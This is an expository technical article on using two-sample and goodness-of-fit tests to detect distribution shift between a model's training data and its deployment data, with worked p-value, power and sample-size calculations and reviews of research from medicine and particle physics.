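# Two-sample and goodness-of-fit tests for detecting distribution shift

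## What it means for deployment data to differ from training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data on which the model later runs. Most of machine learning assumes that training examples and later inputs are independent draws from one probability distribution, and accuracy on held-out data predicts future accuracy only while that assumption holds. When it stops holding, the software may show no sign of failure. The model still returns predictions in the usual format, but more of them may be wrong. Two kinds of hypothesis test, two-sample tests and goodness-of-fit tests, can detect such a change from the data themselves.

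In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts of a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. A changed mix of patients is one possible cause, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. But the alerts may also have been accurate, with more very sick people than the staff could attend to, and the number of alerts alone was not enough to tell which explanation was right.

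Let x be an input, such as a scan or a row of a patient's record, and y the label the model should predict, such as a diagnosis. The training data come from the reference distribution p(x, y), and the data on which the model now runs come from the deployment distribution q(x, y). A monitoring team can't observe either distribution directly. It has a reference sample of n labeled, held-out examples from p, which is usually large, and a batch of m recent observations from q, which is usually small. Labels for the batch arrive late or never. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports delays of 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

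### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs, p(y | x) is the probability of each label for a given input, p(y) is the overall frequency of each label, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

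Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian stays the same.

Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. The course notes *Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022) give the example of a model that predicts COVID-19 test results as the pandemic comes in waves. More people are infected during a wave, but their symptoms are roughly the same as before.

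The remaining kind, concept shift, is a change in p(y | x), the rule that connects inputs to labels. On 13 November 2017 the American Heart Association (2017) and the American College of Cardiology lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The new definition raised the share of US adults counted as having the condition from 32% to 46%, although nobody's blood pressure had changed. A model trained on the old labels would now misclassify a person at 135/85, whom it used to classify correctly. *dashi* (2026), a paper on a software library for characterising shifts, gives sepsis as another medical example, since its definition can change from one set of clinical criteria (SIRS) to another (SOFA).

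Real shifts do not always fit into one of these categories. The blood-pressure change raised the share of positive labels by 14 percentage points, but it is not label shift, because the people who carry the label now have lower readings on average, so p(x | y) changed too. Label shift usually alters p(y | x) as well. At the height of a wave, for example, the same cough is more likely to be COVID-19. Label shift also tends to alter p(x), since more infected people means more coughs among the inputs. Terminology varies too. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives "real drift" as the usual name for a change in p(y | x) and "virtual drift", or sometimes "data drift", for a change in p(x).

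### How a hypothesis test works

Suppose that under p, an image is equally likely to come from hospital A or hospital B. A batch of 20 images arrives, and 15 are from B. Either the mix of hospitals has changed, or the imbalance is due to chance.

A hypothesis test begins with a null hypothesis, a statement that the tester assumes until the data contradict it. Here the null hypothesis is that B's share in q is still one half, and the alternative is that it is not. The tester then computes a test statistic from the data, a number that tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false. One possible statistic here is the distance between the observed count and the expected 10, which is 5 in this batch.

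The tester then needs to know how the statistic behaves when the null hypothesis is true. In this example, the null hypothesis is equivalent to tossing a fair coin 20 times, and the number of heads differs from 10 by at least 5 with probability 0.041. This is the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

Before looking at the batch, the tester also picks a significance level, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. This level caps the false alarm rate, which is the probability of a type I error, or rejecting the null hypothesis when nothing has changed. In the example, a count of 14 would give a p-value of 0.115, so the test rejects only at 15 or more, or at 5 or fewer. Its actual false alarm rate is 4.1%.

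The p-value of 0.041 is the probability of a batch this lopsided if the mix has not changed. Wong's notes introduce these tests through the question of how probable it is that two samples share a distribution, but a p-value does not give that probability. The probability that the mix is unchanged, given this batch, also depends on how often the mix changes.

Power is the probability that the test rejects when a given shift is present, and it depends on both the shift and the sample size. The test on 20 images rejects about 80% of the time if B's share in q has risen to 80%, but only about 13% of the time if it has risen to 60%. With 200 images and a false alarm rate of about 4%, the power against a rise to 60% is roughly 79%.

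Failing to reject does not show that p and q are equal. With 20 images and a true share of 60%, the test fails to reject in 87 out of 100 batches, even though the mix has changed in every one. To claim that two distributions are close, a tester has to say how large a difference would matter and then show that the test would probably have detected a difference that large.

Experiments with real images show the same pattern. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) removed a tenth, half or all of the images of one class from the deployment data. A test on the outputs of an image classifier detected the change 7% of the time with 100 deployment images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested for shifts in photographs of the retina. Their best test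 detected a shift towards lower-quality images 29% of the time with 30 images, 81% with 100 and every time with 500. For a shift in the patients' sex, the same test rejected in 4% to 8% of trials at every batch size up to 500, which is about what false alarms alone would produce. But when trained on 30,000 images instead of 1,000, the test detected that shift 79% of the time.

More data or better training will not remove every blind spot. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026), which discusses the use of the same methods to search for unknown particles in physics, points out that no test can have power against all alternatives. Any choice of statistic favours some departures from the null hypothesis over others.

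### A strange batch of ordinary inputs

In the two-hospital example, each image could easily have come from p, and only the proportions are wrong. A test on a batch can show that the batch as a whole is unlikely to have come from p without identifying any single input as unusual, whereas anomaly detection (also called out-of-distribution detection) judges each input separately.

Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how badly a single-input detector can do when each deployment input is familiar but the proportions have changed. They tested ODIN, which scores each image by how confident a classifier is about it, on handwritten digits, and set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass. When the classifier had never seen a 5, ODIN flagged 80% of the 5s. When the classifier had been trained on all ten digits and the deployment data contained only 5s,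 ODIN flagged 4% of them, slightly less than the 5% of ordinary digits it flags by design. Yet if a tenth of the digits in the training distribution p are 5s, the probability of drawing twenty 5s in a row is one in 10^20.

A change in the mix of inputs can lower a model's accuracy even when its training data included every kind of input. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023) describes a tumour-detection model trained on tissue images from five hospitals. Its overall accuracy was 0.860, but accuracy at the individual hospitals ranged from 0.759 to 0.926. If the model were used only at the hospital with the lowest accuracy, its overall accuracy would fall by ten percentage points. Two of the paper's three batch tests detected a switch to a single hospital well, though the weaker of the two needed at least about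 50 images.

Batch tests are poorly suited to detecting a few strange inputs among many normal ones. With 100 deployment images, Rabanser and colleagues detected shifts 64% of the time on average when all the images were affected, and 25% when only a tenth were. They suggest outlier detection when few inputs are affected, so a deployed system may well need both methods.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

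The blood-pressure example is harder than any of these. Suppose that only the rule for the labels changes, so that q(x) = p(x) but q(y | x) differs from p(y | x), and that the batch has no labels. Any test statistic then depends only on the inputs in the batch and the reference sample. The change doesn't affect the distribution of the inputs, so it doesn't affect the distribution of the statistic either. The test therefore rejects as often as it would without the change, so its power equals its false alarm rate.

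The argument applies to every test on inputs, at any batch size. It also applies to tests on the model's predictions, its confidence or its internal representation of the input, because a fixed model computes all of these from x.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use an identity that shows where the missing information sits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is a measure of discrepancy that is zero only when two distributions are equal, and it splits into two parts:

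KL of q(x, y) from p(x, y) = KL of q(x) from p(x) + average KL of q(y | x) from p(y | x)

The average is over inputs drawn from q. Unlabelled data give information only about the first term, and a change in the label rule alone affects only the second.

Solozobov tested this case on 1.37 million consumer loans by changing the labels but not the borrowers' data. The outputs of four label-free monitors did not change at all in any time window. This was guaranteed because none of the monitors uses labels, and Solozobov presents the result as a structural check rather than a discovery.

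Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, ran a similar experiment on ten datasets, using a detector they had built for models that classify table rows. They swapped the class labels in the deployment batch and kept the inputs. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine datasets, the detector's score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. On the tenth, it rose from 0.57 to 0.79 because sampling by class had also slightly changed the inputs. Real changes in how labels depend on inputs may have similar side effects, which a test can detect, but nobody can count on them occurring.

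The same experiment shows how label shift differs. When the researchers changed the class proportions, the detector scored 0.92 or more on seven of the ten datasets. On two others it stayed near chance, at 0.57 and 0.58, because the classes have such similar inputs that even a large change in their proportions barely changes p(x). A test on unlabelled data can detect label shift only to the extent that the shift changes the distribution of inputs.

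A test on an unlabelled batch therefore has the null hypothesis q(x) = p(x), which is weaker than q(x, y) = p(x, y). Rejecting it does not establish that the shift is harmful, and not rejecting it leaves the label rule unexamined. For that a team needs fresh labels, or someone who reads the new guideline. About the inputs themselves, a tester can put one of two questions:

Two-sample test: same source as this sample?

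Goodness-of-fit test: consistent with this distribution?

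## Choosing the null hypothesis: a known reference or a second sample

Suppose a classifier labelled 20% of its reference inputs as class A and now labels 23% of a batch of 1,000 inputs that way. The strength of this evidence for a shift depends on whether the 20% is exact or estimated. If it is the exact share under p, the right test is a goodness-of-fit test, and chance alone produces a gap this large in about one batch out of 56. If it is an estimate from another 1,000 inputs, the right test is a two-sample test, and chance produces such a gap about one time in ten.

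### Two null hypotheses

A goodness-of-fit test compares q with a distribution p₀ that the tester can specify completely. Its null hypothesis is

H₀: q = p₀

and its only data are the m observations in the batch. A two-sample test has the null hypothesis

H₀: q = p

where the tester knows neither distribution. Its data are the batch and the n observations in the reference sample.

Statisticians also call the goodness-of-fit test the one-sample test, and the two-sample test the test of homogeneity. *Asymptotically Optimal Tests for One- and Two-Sample Problems* (2026) proves that, for both problems, a test based on the KL divergence is optimal as the samples grow. The goodness-of-fit test uses the divergence between the frequencies in the batch and p₀. The two-sample test replaces p₀ with the frequencies in the reference sample.

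A test's name does not always show which type it is. The documentation for SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, describes the function *ks_2samp* as a two-sample test "for goodness of fit". The inputs are a better guide, since a function that takes two arrays of observations performs a two-sample test.

The null hypothesis q = p₀ specifies a single distribution, so the tester can calculate or simulate how any statistic behaves when nothing has changed. The null hypothesis q = p holds whenever the two distributions are equal, whatever they are, so a valid two-sample test must keep its false alarm rate at or below the significance level for every distribution that p and q could share.

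There are two common ways to set the threshold. Some statistics have nearly the same null distribution for a wide range of data distributions, so one table of thresholds works for all of them. For other statistics, the tester can use a permutation test, which pools the two samples, picks m of the n + m observations at random to stand in for the batch, recomputes the statistic, and repeats the process many times. If q = p, the real batch is another random pick from the pool, so its statistic should not stand out from the rest.

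Teams that monitor a model rarely know the reference distribution p. One exception is when the reference is itself a computer program. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether companies selling access to an open-weight language model from Meta were serving the model Meta had released. Their two-sample test compared text from each service with text from the released weights and flagged 11 of 31 services.

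Anyone with the released weights can also compute the exact probability of a given output, but a full goodness-of-fit test needs the probability of every possible output. With 25 prompts and outputs of 50 tokens (word fragments), there are about 5 × 10^256 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore computed probabilities only for the outputs they observed. With fewer than 1,000 outputs, the best of these approximate tests had more power than the two-sample tests, but with larger samples it had less. The lower power surprised the researchers, because access to exact probabilities should only help, and they suggest that the approximation introduced a bias. Access to p₀ is therefore not enough for a proper goodness-of-fit test unless the tester can also compute everything that the statistic requires from it.

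### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in both forms

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applies when each input yields a single continuous number, such as the classifier's confidence. F(x) is the share of a distribution at or below x, so it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The test statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the curves of F for the two distributions being compared.

In the goodness-of-fit form, one curve comes from the batch and the other is the exact curve of p₀. In the two-sample form, both curves come from data. Wong gives the rejection rule for each. At a significance level of 0.05 and with reasonably large samples, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if

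Goodness of fit: D > 1.36 √(1/m)

Two-sample: D > 1.36 √(1/m + 1/n)

The two rules differ only in the term 1/n, which allows for sampling error in the reference curve. For a batch of 1,000, the goodness-of-fit threshold is a gap of 0.043. The two-sample threshold is 0.047 with a reference sample of 5,000, and 0.061 with a reference sample of 1,000.

These thresholds assume continuous data. For categories, such as the class that a model predicts, the usual choice is a chi-squared test.

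### The chi-squared test in both forms

Suppose that there are C categories, that p₀ gives category j the probability p_j, and that the batch contains O_j observations in that category. Pearson's chi-squared test of fit compares each observed count with the expected count, m p_j:

X² = sum over j of (O_j − m p_j)² / (m p_j)

The chi-squared test of homogeneity replaces the known probabilities with a second row of counts. Rabanser and colleagues used it to compare the classes that a model predicted on reference images with those it predicted on deployment images. The table has one row for each sample and one column for each category. The expected count in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by n + m. The statistic is again the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected, now over all 2C cells. Under the null hypothesis, both statistics approximately follow a chi-squared distribution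 with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

These formulas look less alike than the two Kolmogorov–Smirnov rules, but some algebra brings out the same pattern. Write a_j for the share of category j in the batch, b_j for its share in the reference sample, and r_j for its share in the two samples pooled together. Then

Fit: X² = sum over j of (a_j − p_j)² / [p_j (1/m)]

Homogeneity: X² = sum over j of (a_j − b_j)² / [r_j (1/m + 1/n)]

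Again, 1/m + 1/n replaces 1/m. The pooled share r_j also replaces p_j, because both samples estimate the same probability if the null hypothesis is true. The reciprocal of 1/m + 1/n is nm/(n + m), which *Two-Sample Homogeneity Test via Entropic Optimal Transport* (2026) calls the effective sample size. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches m and the two-sample test becomes the goodness-of-fit test.

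### One batch, three p-values

With only two categories, class A and everything else, the chi-squared statistic is the square of z, the gap between the two shares divided by its standard error. The standard error is the typical size of the gap when it is due to chance alone. In the example from the start of this section, the gap is 0.03.

If 20% is exact, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) = 0.0126, so z is 2.37 and the p-value is 0.018.

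Suppose instead that the 20% came from 5,000 reference inputs, 1,000 of which were in class A. The batch adds 230 more, so the pooled share is 1,230 / 6,000 = 0.205. The standard error is √(0.205 × 0.795 × (1/1,000 + 1/5,000)) = 0.0140. For a reference sample of 1,000, the same calculation uses a pooled share of 0.215.

| Source of the 20% | Standard error | z | X² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
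| Exact | 0.0126 | 2.37 | 5.63 | 0.018 |
| 5,000 reference inputs | 0.0140 | 2.15 | 4.60 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 reference inputs | 0.0184 | 1.63 | 2.67 | 0.10 |

At a significance level of 0.05, the 230 inputs lead to a rejection if the 20% reference share is known exactly or estimated from 5,000 inputs, but not if it is estimated from 1,000. The extra caution is justified because a sample of 1,000 can easily show 20% when the true share is 21% or 22%, which would make a batch with 23% much less surprising.

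### The cost of treating a sample as exact

A team can easily run the wrong test by measuring the share of class A on its reference sample, writing "20%" in a configuration file, and comparing every later batch with that number as if it were exact. The false alarm rate is then higher than the team thinks, and a short calculation shows by how much.

Let σ² be the variance of a single observation. The batch average has variance σ²/m and the reference average has variance σ²/n. Since the two samples are independent, the variance of the gap between the averages is the sum:

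σ²/m + σ²/n = (σ²/m)(1 + m/n)

A tester who takes the reference average as exact uses σ²/m alone, and so underestimates the variance by a factor of 1 + m/n. The resulting z has a standard deviation of √(1 + m/n) instead of 1. A nominal 5% test rejects when z is beyond 1.96 in either direction, so its real false alarm rate is

2Φ(−1.96 / √(1 + m/n))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at or below x. For a nominal 0.1% test, 3.29 replaces 1.96.

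| Reference size | Variance factor | False alarms, nominal 5% test | False alarms, nominal 0.1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = m | 2.00 | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| n = 5m | 1.20 | 7.4% | 0.27% |
| n = 16m | 1.06 | 5.7% | 0.14% |
| n = 100m | 1.01 | 5.1% | 0.11% |

The strict test's false alarm rate rises by a larger factor. When the reference sample and the batch are the same size, a test that should give one false alarm in 1,000 batches gives 20. These rates are averages over all the reference samples a team might have drawn, but a team that reuses one reference sample for many batches carries the same sampling error into every test.

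This problem arises in some early medical trials, where every patient receives the new treatment and researchers compare survival with a reference curve for standard care. The usual test treats that curve as exact, although it commonly comes from the records of earlier patients. *Reference curve sampling variability in one–sample log–rank tests* (Danzer, Feld and colleagues, 2022) derives the formula above for this test when the old and new patients enter and leave observation in the same pattern. The paper then simulates 100,000 trials per setting in which the new treatment makes no difference.

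The nominal 5% test gave false alarms in 14.3% to 16.9% of trials when there were equal numbers of old and new patients, and in 5.7% to 6.3% when there were 16 times as many old patients as new ones. Enlarging both groups to 200 patients each still left the false alarm rate above 16%, because the rate depends on the ratio of the sample sizes.

The remedy is simple if the size of the reference sample, n, was recorded. Feld, Danzer and colleagues (2024), in *Two-sample survival tests based on control arm summary statistics*, divide the one-sample z by √(1 + m/n), where m is the size of the batch. They used German insurance data to compare the survival of 2,632 obese heart-attack patients with that of 10,061 patients who were not obese. Taking the larger group's survival curve as exact gave a p-value of 0.032, and the correction raised it to 0.056. A standard two-sample test on the complete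 records gave 0.0503, just short of significance at the 5% level. Ignoring the sampling error in the reference therefore changed the test's result, even though the reference sample was almost four times the size of the batch.

Feld and colleagues also reconstructed individual patient records from the published curve and ran the two-sample test on them. The p-value was 0.045, on the wrong side of the significance threshold. They warn that small reconstruction errors can add up over the course of such a test.

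In the class-share example with 5,000 reference inputs, the correction lowers z from 2.37 to 2.17, close to the 2.15 from the full two-sample calculation. If a team fits a density model to its reference sample and uses it as p₀, similar care is needed, because the model reproduces the sample's errors and may add its own.

### A sample in place of a distribution

Monitoring a deployed model seems to fall between the two tests. The team wants to know whether a batch fits the model's training distribution, which sounds like a goodness-of-fit question, but the team has only a sample from that distribution, as in a two-sample test.

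Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* that the reference distribution is normally available only as a set of data, not as a formula. In particle physics, for example, that set may be a large number of simulated collisions. In practice, then, a goodness-of-fit test is a two-sample test in which the two data sets have different roles. The team tests the batch against the reference sample, which stands in for a distribution and which they can often enlarge. When the reference sample size n is much larger than the batch size m, the outcome hardly depends on which reference sample the team drew.

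Grosso and colleagues expect no significant gain in power once n exceeds about 5m, and describe a reference sample a few times larger than the batch as "perfect" by comparison. But at n = 5m, a team that treats the reference as exact still gets false alarms 7.4% of the time instead of 5%. A reference sample can therefore be large enough for power but too small for its error to be ignored in the p-value. To account for this error when calibrating their test, Grosso and colleagues draw many artificial batches from the reference distribution and redraw the reference sample as well.

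Grosso, Lai and colleagues (2023) give an example from routine monitoring of particle detectors in *Fast kernel methods for Data Quality Monitoring as a goodness-of-fit test*. They recorded about 300,000 events while a detector was working normally, then compared batches of 250 to 1,000 new events with a reference sample of 2,000. To calibrate the test, they ran the same comparison on artificial batches of normal events that were independent of the reference sample.

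The same idea works for the class shares. Suppose the stored figure is 20% but the true share under p is 21%. Fresh batches from p will then centre on 21%, and a team that records how far they fall from 20% will see that a batch with 23% is less unusual than the formula for an exact share suggests. This method needs a lot of data. Building 300 separate artificial batches of 1,000 takes 300,000 observations, and the smallest p-value a team can then estimate reliably is about 1/300.

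Bressler, Savoray and Zurgil (2024), in *Learning New Physics from Data*, object to the asymmetric approach when the samples are of similar size. They examine the method used by Grosso and colleagues, which trains a neural network or similar model to estimate how the batch's distribution differs from the reference. They point out that the method's formula amounts to a null hypothesis that the batch follows p and that p is exactly the distribution observed in the reference sample. Under that hypothesis, any value missing from the reference sample has probability zero. If the batch contains such a value, the evidence against the null hypothesis can become infinite, even though unseen values are common in continuous data.

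In simulations by Bressler and colleagues, both samples came from the same distribution. When the reference sample was 100 times the size of the batch and the network's weights were limited, the test statistic followed the predicted chi-squared distribution. When the samples were the same size, the statistic departed significantly from that distribution, so p-values from the theoretical distribution would have been wrong. Bressler and colleagues propose a symmetric version of the test that works for any ratio of sample sizes. Their objection applies fully to a team that takes its threshold from the theoretical distribution, but less to one that calibrates on artificial data, as Grosso and colleagues do, because that procedure does not require the statistic to follow a theoretical distribution.

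### Which null describes a deployed system

Rabanser and colleagues test the null hypothesis p(x) = q(x), which treats the two samples alike. Swapping the reference and deployment images would leave their Kolmogorov–Smirnov and chi-squared statistics unchanged. *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (Ackerman, Barash and colleagues, 2022) describes drift detection similarly. Its example compares 1,000 US loan applicants from January 2021 with 1,000 from July. Each group is a random sample from a larger population that nobody has observed in full, and the test compares those populations.

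This symmetric description fits a comparison between two periods of deployment, or between two hospitals that use the same model, where neither side is the standard and the samples are often similar in size. It also fits a reference sample that is small or of doubtful quality. A rejection then shows that the samples differ but not which one is unusual, so the team should examine both.

The asymmetric description fits the more common case of a fixed model with a large, carefully checked reference sample and a small new batch. In the detector study, people inspected the reference data offline before they were used as a standard. That inspection justifies attributing a rejection to the batch, because the test's calculation doesn't identify which sample is at fault.

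A team can also combine the two approaches. *LOTTERY* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two-sample null hypothesis, with both distributions unknown, but splits a large reference sample into three parts. It uses the first to learn what normal data look like, the second to put the resulting scores on a common scale, and the third for a permutation test against the batch. The statistic treats the reference sample and the batch very differently, but the p-value accounts for the sampling error in both. This approach is better for most deployed models because it takes advantage of the large reference sample without treating it as the exact distribution.

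### What each test requires

A goodness-of-fit test is valid if p₀ comes from a specification rather than from data, as when a system assigns users to two groups with equal probability, or when the tester can compute a program's output probabilities. The tester must be able to calculate every expected value in the statistic or simulate as many batches from p₀ as the calibration needs. The tester then only has to collect the batch being tested.

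If the reference is a sample, the default is a two-sample test, and the data the team has to store depends on the statistic. The chi-squared test of homogeneity needs only the class counts, such as 1,000 out of 5,000, so the team can still run it after privacy rules have forced them to delete the inputs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs all n reference values of the quantity it compares. A permutation test needs individual reference observations that were not used to train the model or design the statistic.

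A team that can draw fresh reference data at will can also compute any statistic and calibrate it on new batches of size m. Gao and colleagues did this with the released language models, drawing both samples from the reference 1,000 times. They repeated some of the experiments with permutation tests, which need no extra reference data, and found similar power.

Treating a large reference sample as exact is sometimes acceptable. By the formula above, a nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate below 5.5% once n is more than about 23 times m. But the two-sample formula takes no more effort, so there is little reason to use this shortcut if n is on record. If the team has kept only the 20% figure, without n, and can't draw new reference data, it can't run a valid test of either kind. The p-value for a batch with 23% could then be 0.018, 0.10 or higher, depending on n.

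## How much data each side needs

To plan a test, a team chooses the smallest shift it wants to detect and works out how many observations that takes. If the test compares a single average or share, knowing the reference distribution exactly reduces the batch needed by at most half, compared with using two samples of equal size. The saving can be far larger if the shift could lie anywhere in a distribution over many categories.

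### A single average or share

The gap between a batch average and a reference average has variance σ²/N, where

N = nm / (n + m)

is the effective sample size, as in the chi-squared test of homogeneity. It is m/2 when n = m, 0.83m when n = 5m, and m when the reference is exact.

For a test at the 0.05 level to have 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold, and another 0.84 so that four batches in five pass it. To detect a gap of Δ, the team therefore needs

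N = 7.84 σ² / Δ²

Suppose the share of class A rises from 20% to 23%. Then σ² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a team that knows the 20% exactly needs a batch of N ≈ 1,400. With a reference sample five times the size of the batch (n = 5m), it needs a batch of 1,680, and with equal samples it needs 2,800 on each side. Going from n = 5m to an exact reference reduces the batch by only a sixth, which is consistent with Grosso and colleagues' expectation that the benefit of a larger reference sample levels off at about that ratio.

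Often the reference sample already exists and the team can choose only the batch size m. Since N is always smaller than n, this test can't reach 80% power with a reference sample of 1,400 or fewer, however large the batch. The batch must contain about 4,700 inputs if the reference sample has 2,000, and about 1,600 if it has 10,000.

### Many categories

Now suppose that each input falls into one of k categories, such as diagnosis codes or words, and that a shift could affect any of them. The usual measure of the size of the shift is the L1 distance:

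sum over j of |p_j − q_j|

The L1 distance is 0 when the distributions are equal and 2 when they have no category in common. The rise from 20% to 23% gives an L1 distance of 0.06, because class A's share grows by 0.03 and the other classes' shares shrink by a total of 0.03. Some papers use the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance, but this changes only the constants in what follows.

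Let ε be the smallest distance that the test has to detect. Computer scientists call the goodness-of-fit problem identity testing and the two-sample problem closeness testing. In both, the test must accept with probability at least 2/3 when q = p, and reject with probability at least 2/3 when the distance is ε or more. For distances in between, either answer is acceptable. The sample complexity is the smallest number of observations with which some test can meet these requirements for every possible p and q. Up to a constant factor, it is

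Identity testing: √k / ε²

Closeness testing, for each sample: the larger of k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and √k / ε²

*A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2020) reviews the proofs for identity testing, and *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) settled how much data closeness testing needs. Estimating a whole distribution to within ε takes far more data, on the order of k/ε² samples for k categories. With a million categories and a fixed ε, identity testing needs 1,000 samples, closeness testing 10,000 and estimation 1,000,000, ignoring constants. A test can therefore work even when most categories never appear in either sample.

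Knowing p helps less when the shift is smaller. With a million categories, it reduces the data needed by a factor of ten at ε = 1 but only by about two at ε = 0.1. Once ε falls below k^(−1/4), here about 0.03, the two problems need the same order of magnitude of data.

### Counting repeats

Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair matches with probability 1/365. The identity-testing rate has the same origin. A batch of m observations forms m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and *ℓ_p Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) derives the expected number of pairs that fall in the same category:

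[m(m − 1) / 2] × sum over j of q_j²

The sum of the squared category probabilities is smallest, at 1/k, when all k categories are equally likely. So if the reference distribution is uniform, any shift increases the expected number of matches.

If there are a million equally likely categories and q is spread evenly over only half of them, then ε = 1. In a batch of 5,000, the expected number of matches is 12.5 without the shift and 25 with it. A test that rejects at 19 or more matches has a false alarm rate of about 5% and a power of about 91%. In a batch of 500, the expected numbers are 0.12 and 0.25, so most batches contain no match with or without the shift. A batch with no match is a list of 500 different categories, which is no evidence of a shift because the tester doesn't know which half q might use.

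A smaller shift takes more matches to detect. An L1 distance of ε raises the expected number of matches by a factor of at least 1 + ε². If M matches are expected without a shift, the count varies randomly by about √M, so the increase becomes detectable once ε²M exceeds √M, or M exceeds 1/ε⁴. Since M is about m²/2k, m must be on the order of √k/ε². The first analysis of this test, by Goldreich and Ron, showed only that a sample size on the order of √k/ε⁴ is enough, but *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that counting matches achieves the best possible rate.

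Most reference distributions are not uniform. One method in Canonne's survey, which requires knowing the reference distribution p, sorts the categories into groups within which p is nearly uniform, then checks each group for excess matches.

### Why two unknown distributions are harder

When p is unknown, common categories can hide a change in rare ones. Suppose p and q share 5,000 common categories, each with probability 1/10,000, which together produce half of all observations. The other half come from rare categories, each with probability 1/1,000,000, and p and q share none of them. There are about a million categories in all, and the L1 distance between p and q is 1.

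A tester who knew p would soon notice that q produces categories that p never does. The change is much harder to detect from two samples of 1,000, because most rare categories appear only once whether or not the distribution has changed. The tester has to rely on matches between the two samples. The common categories produce about 50 matches, give or take 8. If p and q were equal, the rare categories would add half a match on average, which is too small a difference to detect against that variation.

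With larger samples, the tester can identify the common categories and discount them. At 20,000 observations on each side, a common category appears about twice per sample, while any given rare one appears in about one sample in 50. The tester can start to tell them apart at around k^(2/3) = 10,000 observations, when each common category appears about once per sample.

The statistic of Chan and colleagues has this discount built in. Let X_j and Y_j be the counts of category j in two samples of size m. Then

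Z = sum over j of [(X_j − Y_j)² − X_j − Y_j] / (X_j + Y_j)

over the categories that appear at least once. A category with a single observation contributes 0. One with two observations contributes +1 if both are in the same sample and −1 if there is one in each. When p = q, these two outcomes are equally likely, and Z averages zero. The denominator keeps the common categories from dominating the sum. For samples of equal size, Z is just the chi-squared statistic for homogeneity minus the number of categories observed.

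When m is smaller than k, a shift of ε raises the average of Z to at least about m²ε²/k, while Z varies randomly by about √m. The shift can be detected once the average exceeds this random variation, which requires m on the order of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), the closeness rate.

### Trading reference data for batch data

Bhattacharya and Valiant (2015), in *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples*, worked out how far a large reference sample can make up for a small batch. If n is at least k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and ε is greater than k^(−1/12), the batch size has to be on the order of

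m = the larger of k / (√n ε²) and √k / ε²

They also proved that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a million categories and a fixed ε, ignoring constants, the formula gives:

| Reference size n | Batch size m |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| p known exactly | 1,000 |

A hundredfold increase in reference data reduces the required batch to a tenth of its size, whereas for a single average the same increase would at best halve it. Once n reaches k, more reference data can improve only the constant factor. The two samples can swap roles, so the formula also covers a reference sample that is too small. With 5,000 reference observations, the batch would need about 40,000.

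With a million categories, the condition on ε requires a value above 0.32, which is a large shift. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2020) proved the same trade-off for every ε in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability*.

Bhattacharya and Valiant adapt the earlier statistic to unequal samples. With X_j now the count in the reference sample and Y_j the count in the batch, it becomes

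Z = sum over j of [(mX_j − nY_j)² − (m²X_j + n²Y_j)] / (X_j + Y_j)

Multiplying each count by the size of the other sample puts the counts on the same scale. For very common categories, the full test compares the observed frequencies directly. It also needs an extra check when n is close to k and m is close to √k. By the birthday calculation, a few categories may then appear twice in the batch and, by chance, not at all in the reference sample. Each such category adds n² to Z, about as much as the rejection threshold. The extra check counts the categories that appear twice in the batch, but gives less weight to those frequent in the reference sample.

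The statistic Z can also work with small samples. Bhattacharya and Valiant recorded the word following each of 1,000 occurrences of "wolf" in Google Books. They compared this list with 50 to 1,000 next words from other occurrences of "wolf", and then with next words for "fox", using only the 100 most common ones. Z clearly separated the two cases, while the distance between the observed frequencies was about the same in both over much of the range of sample sizes, because two small samples from a long list of words look very different even when they share a source.

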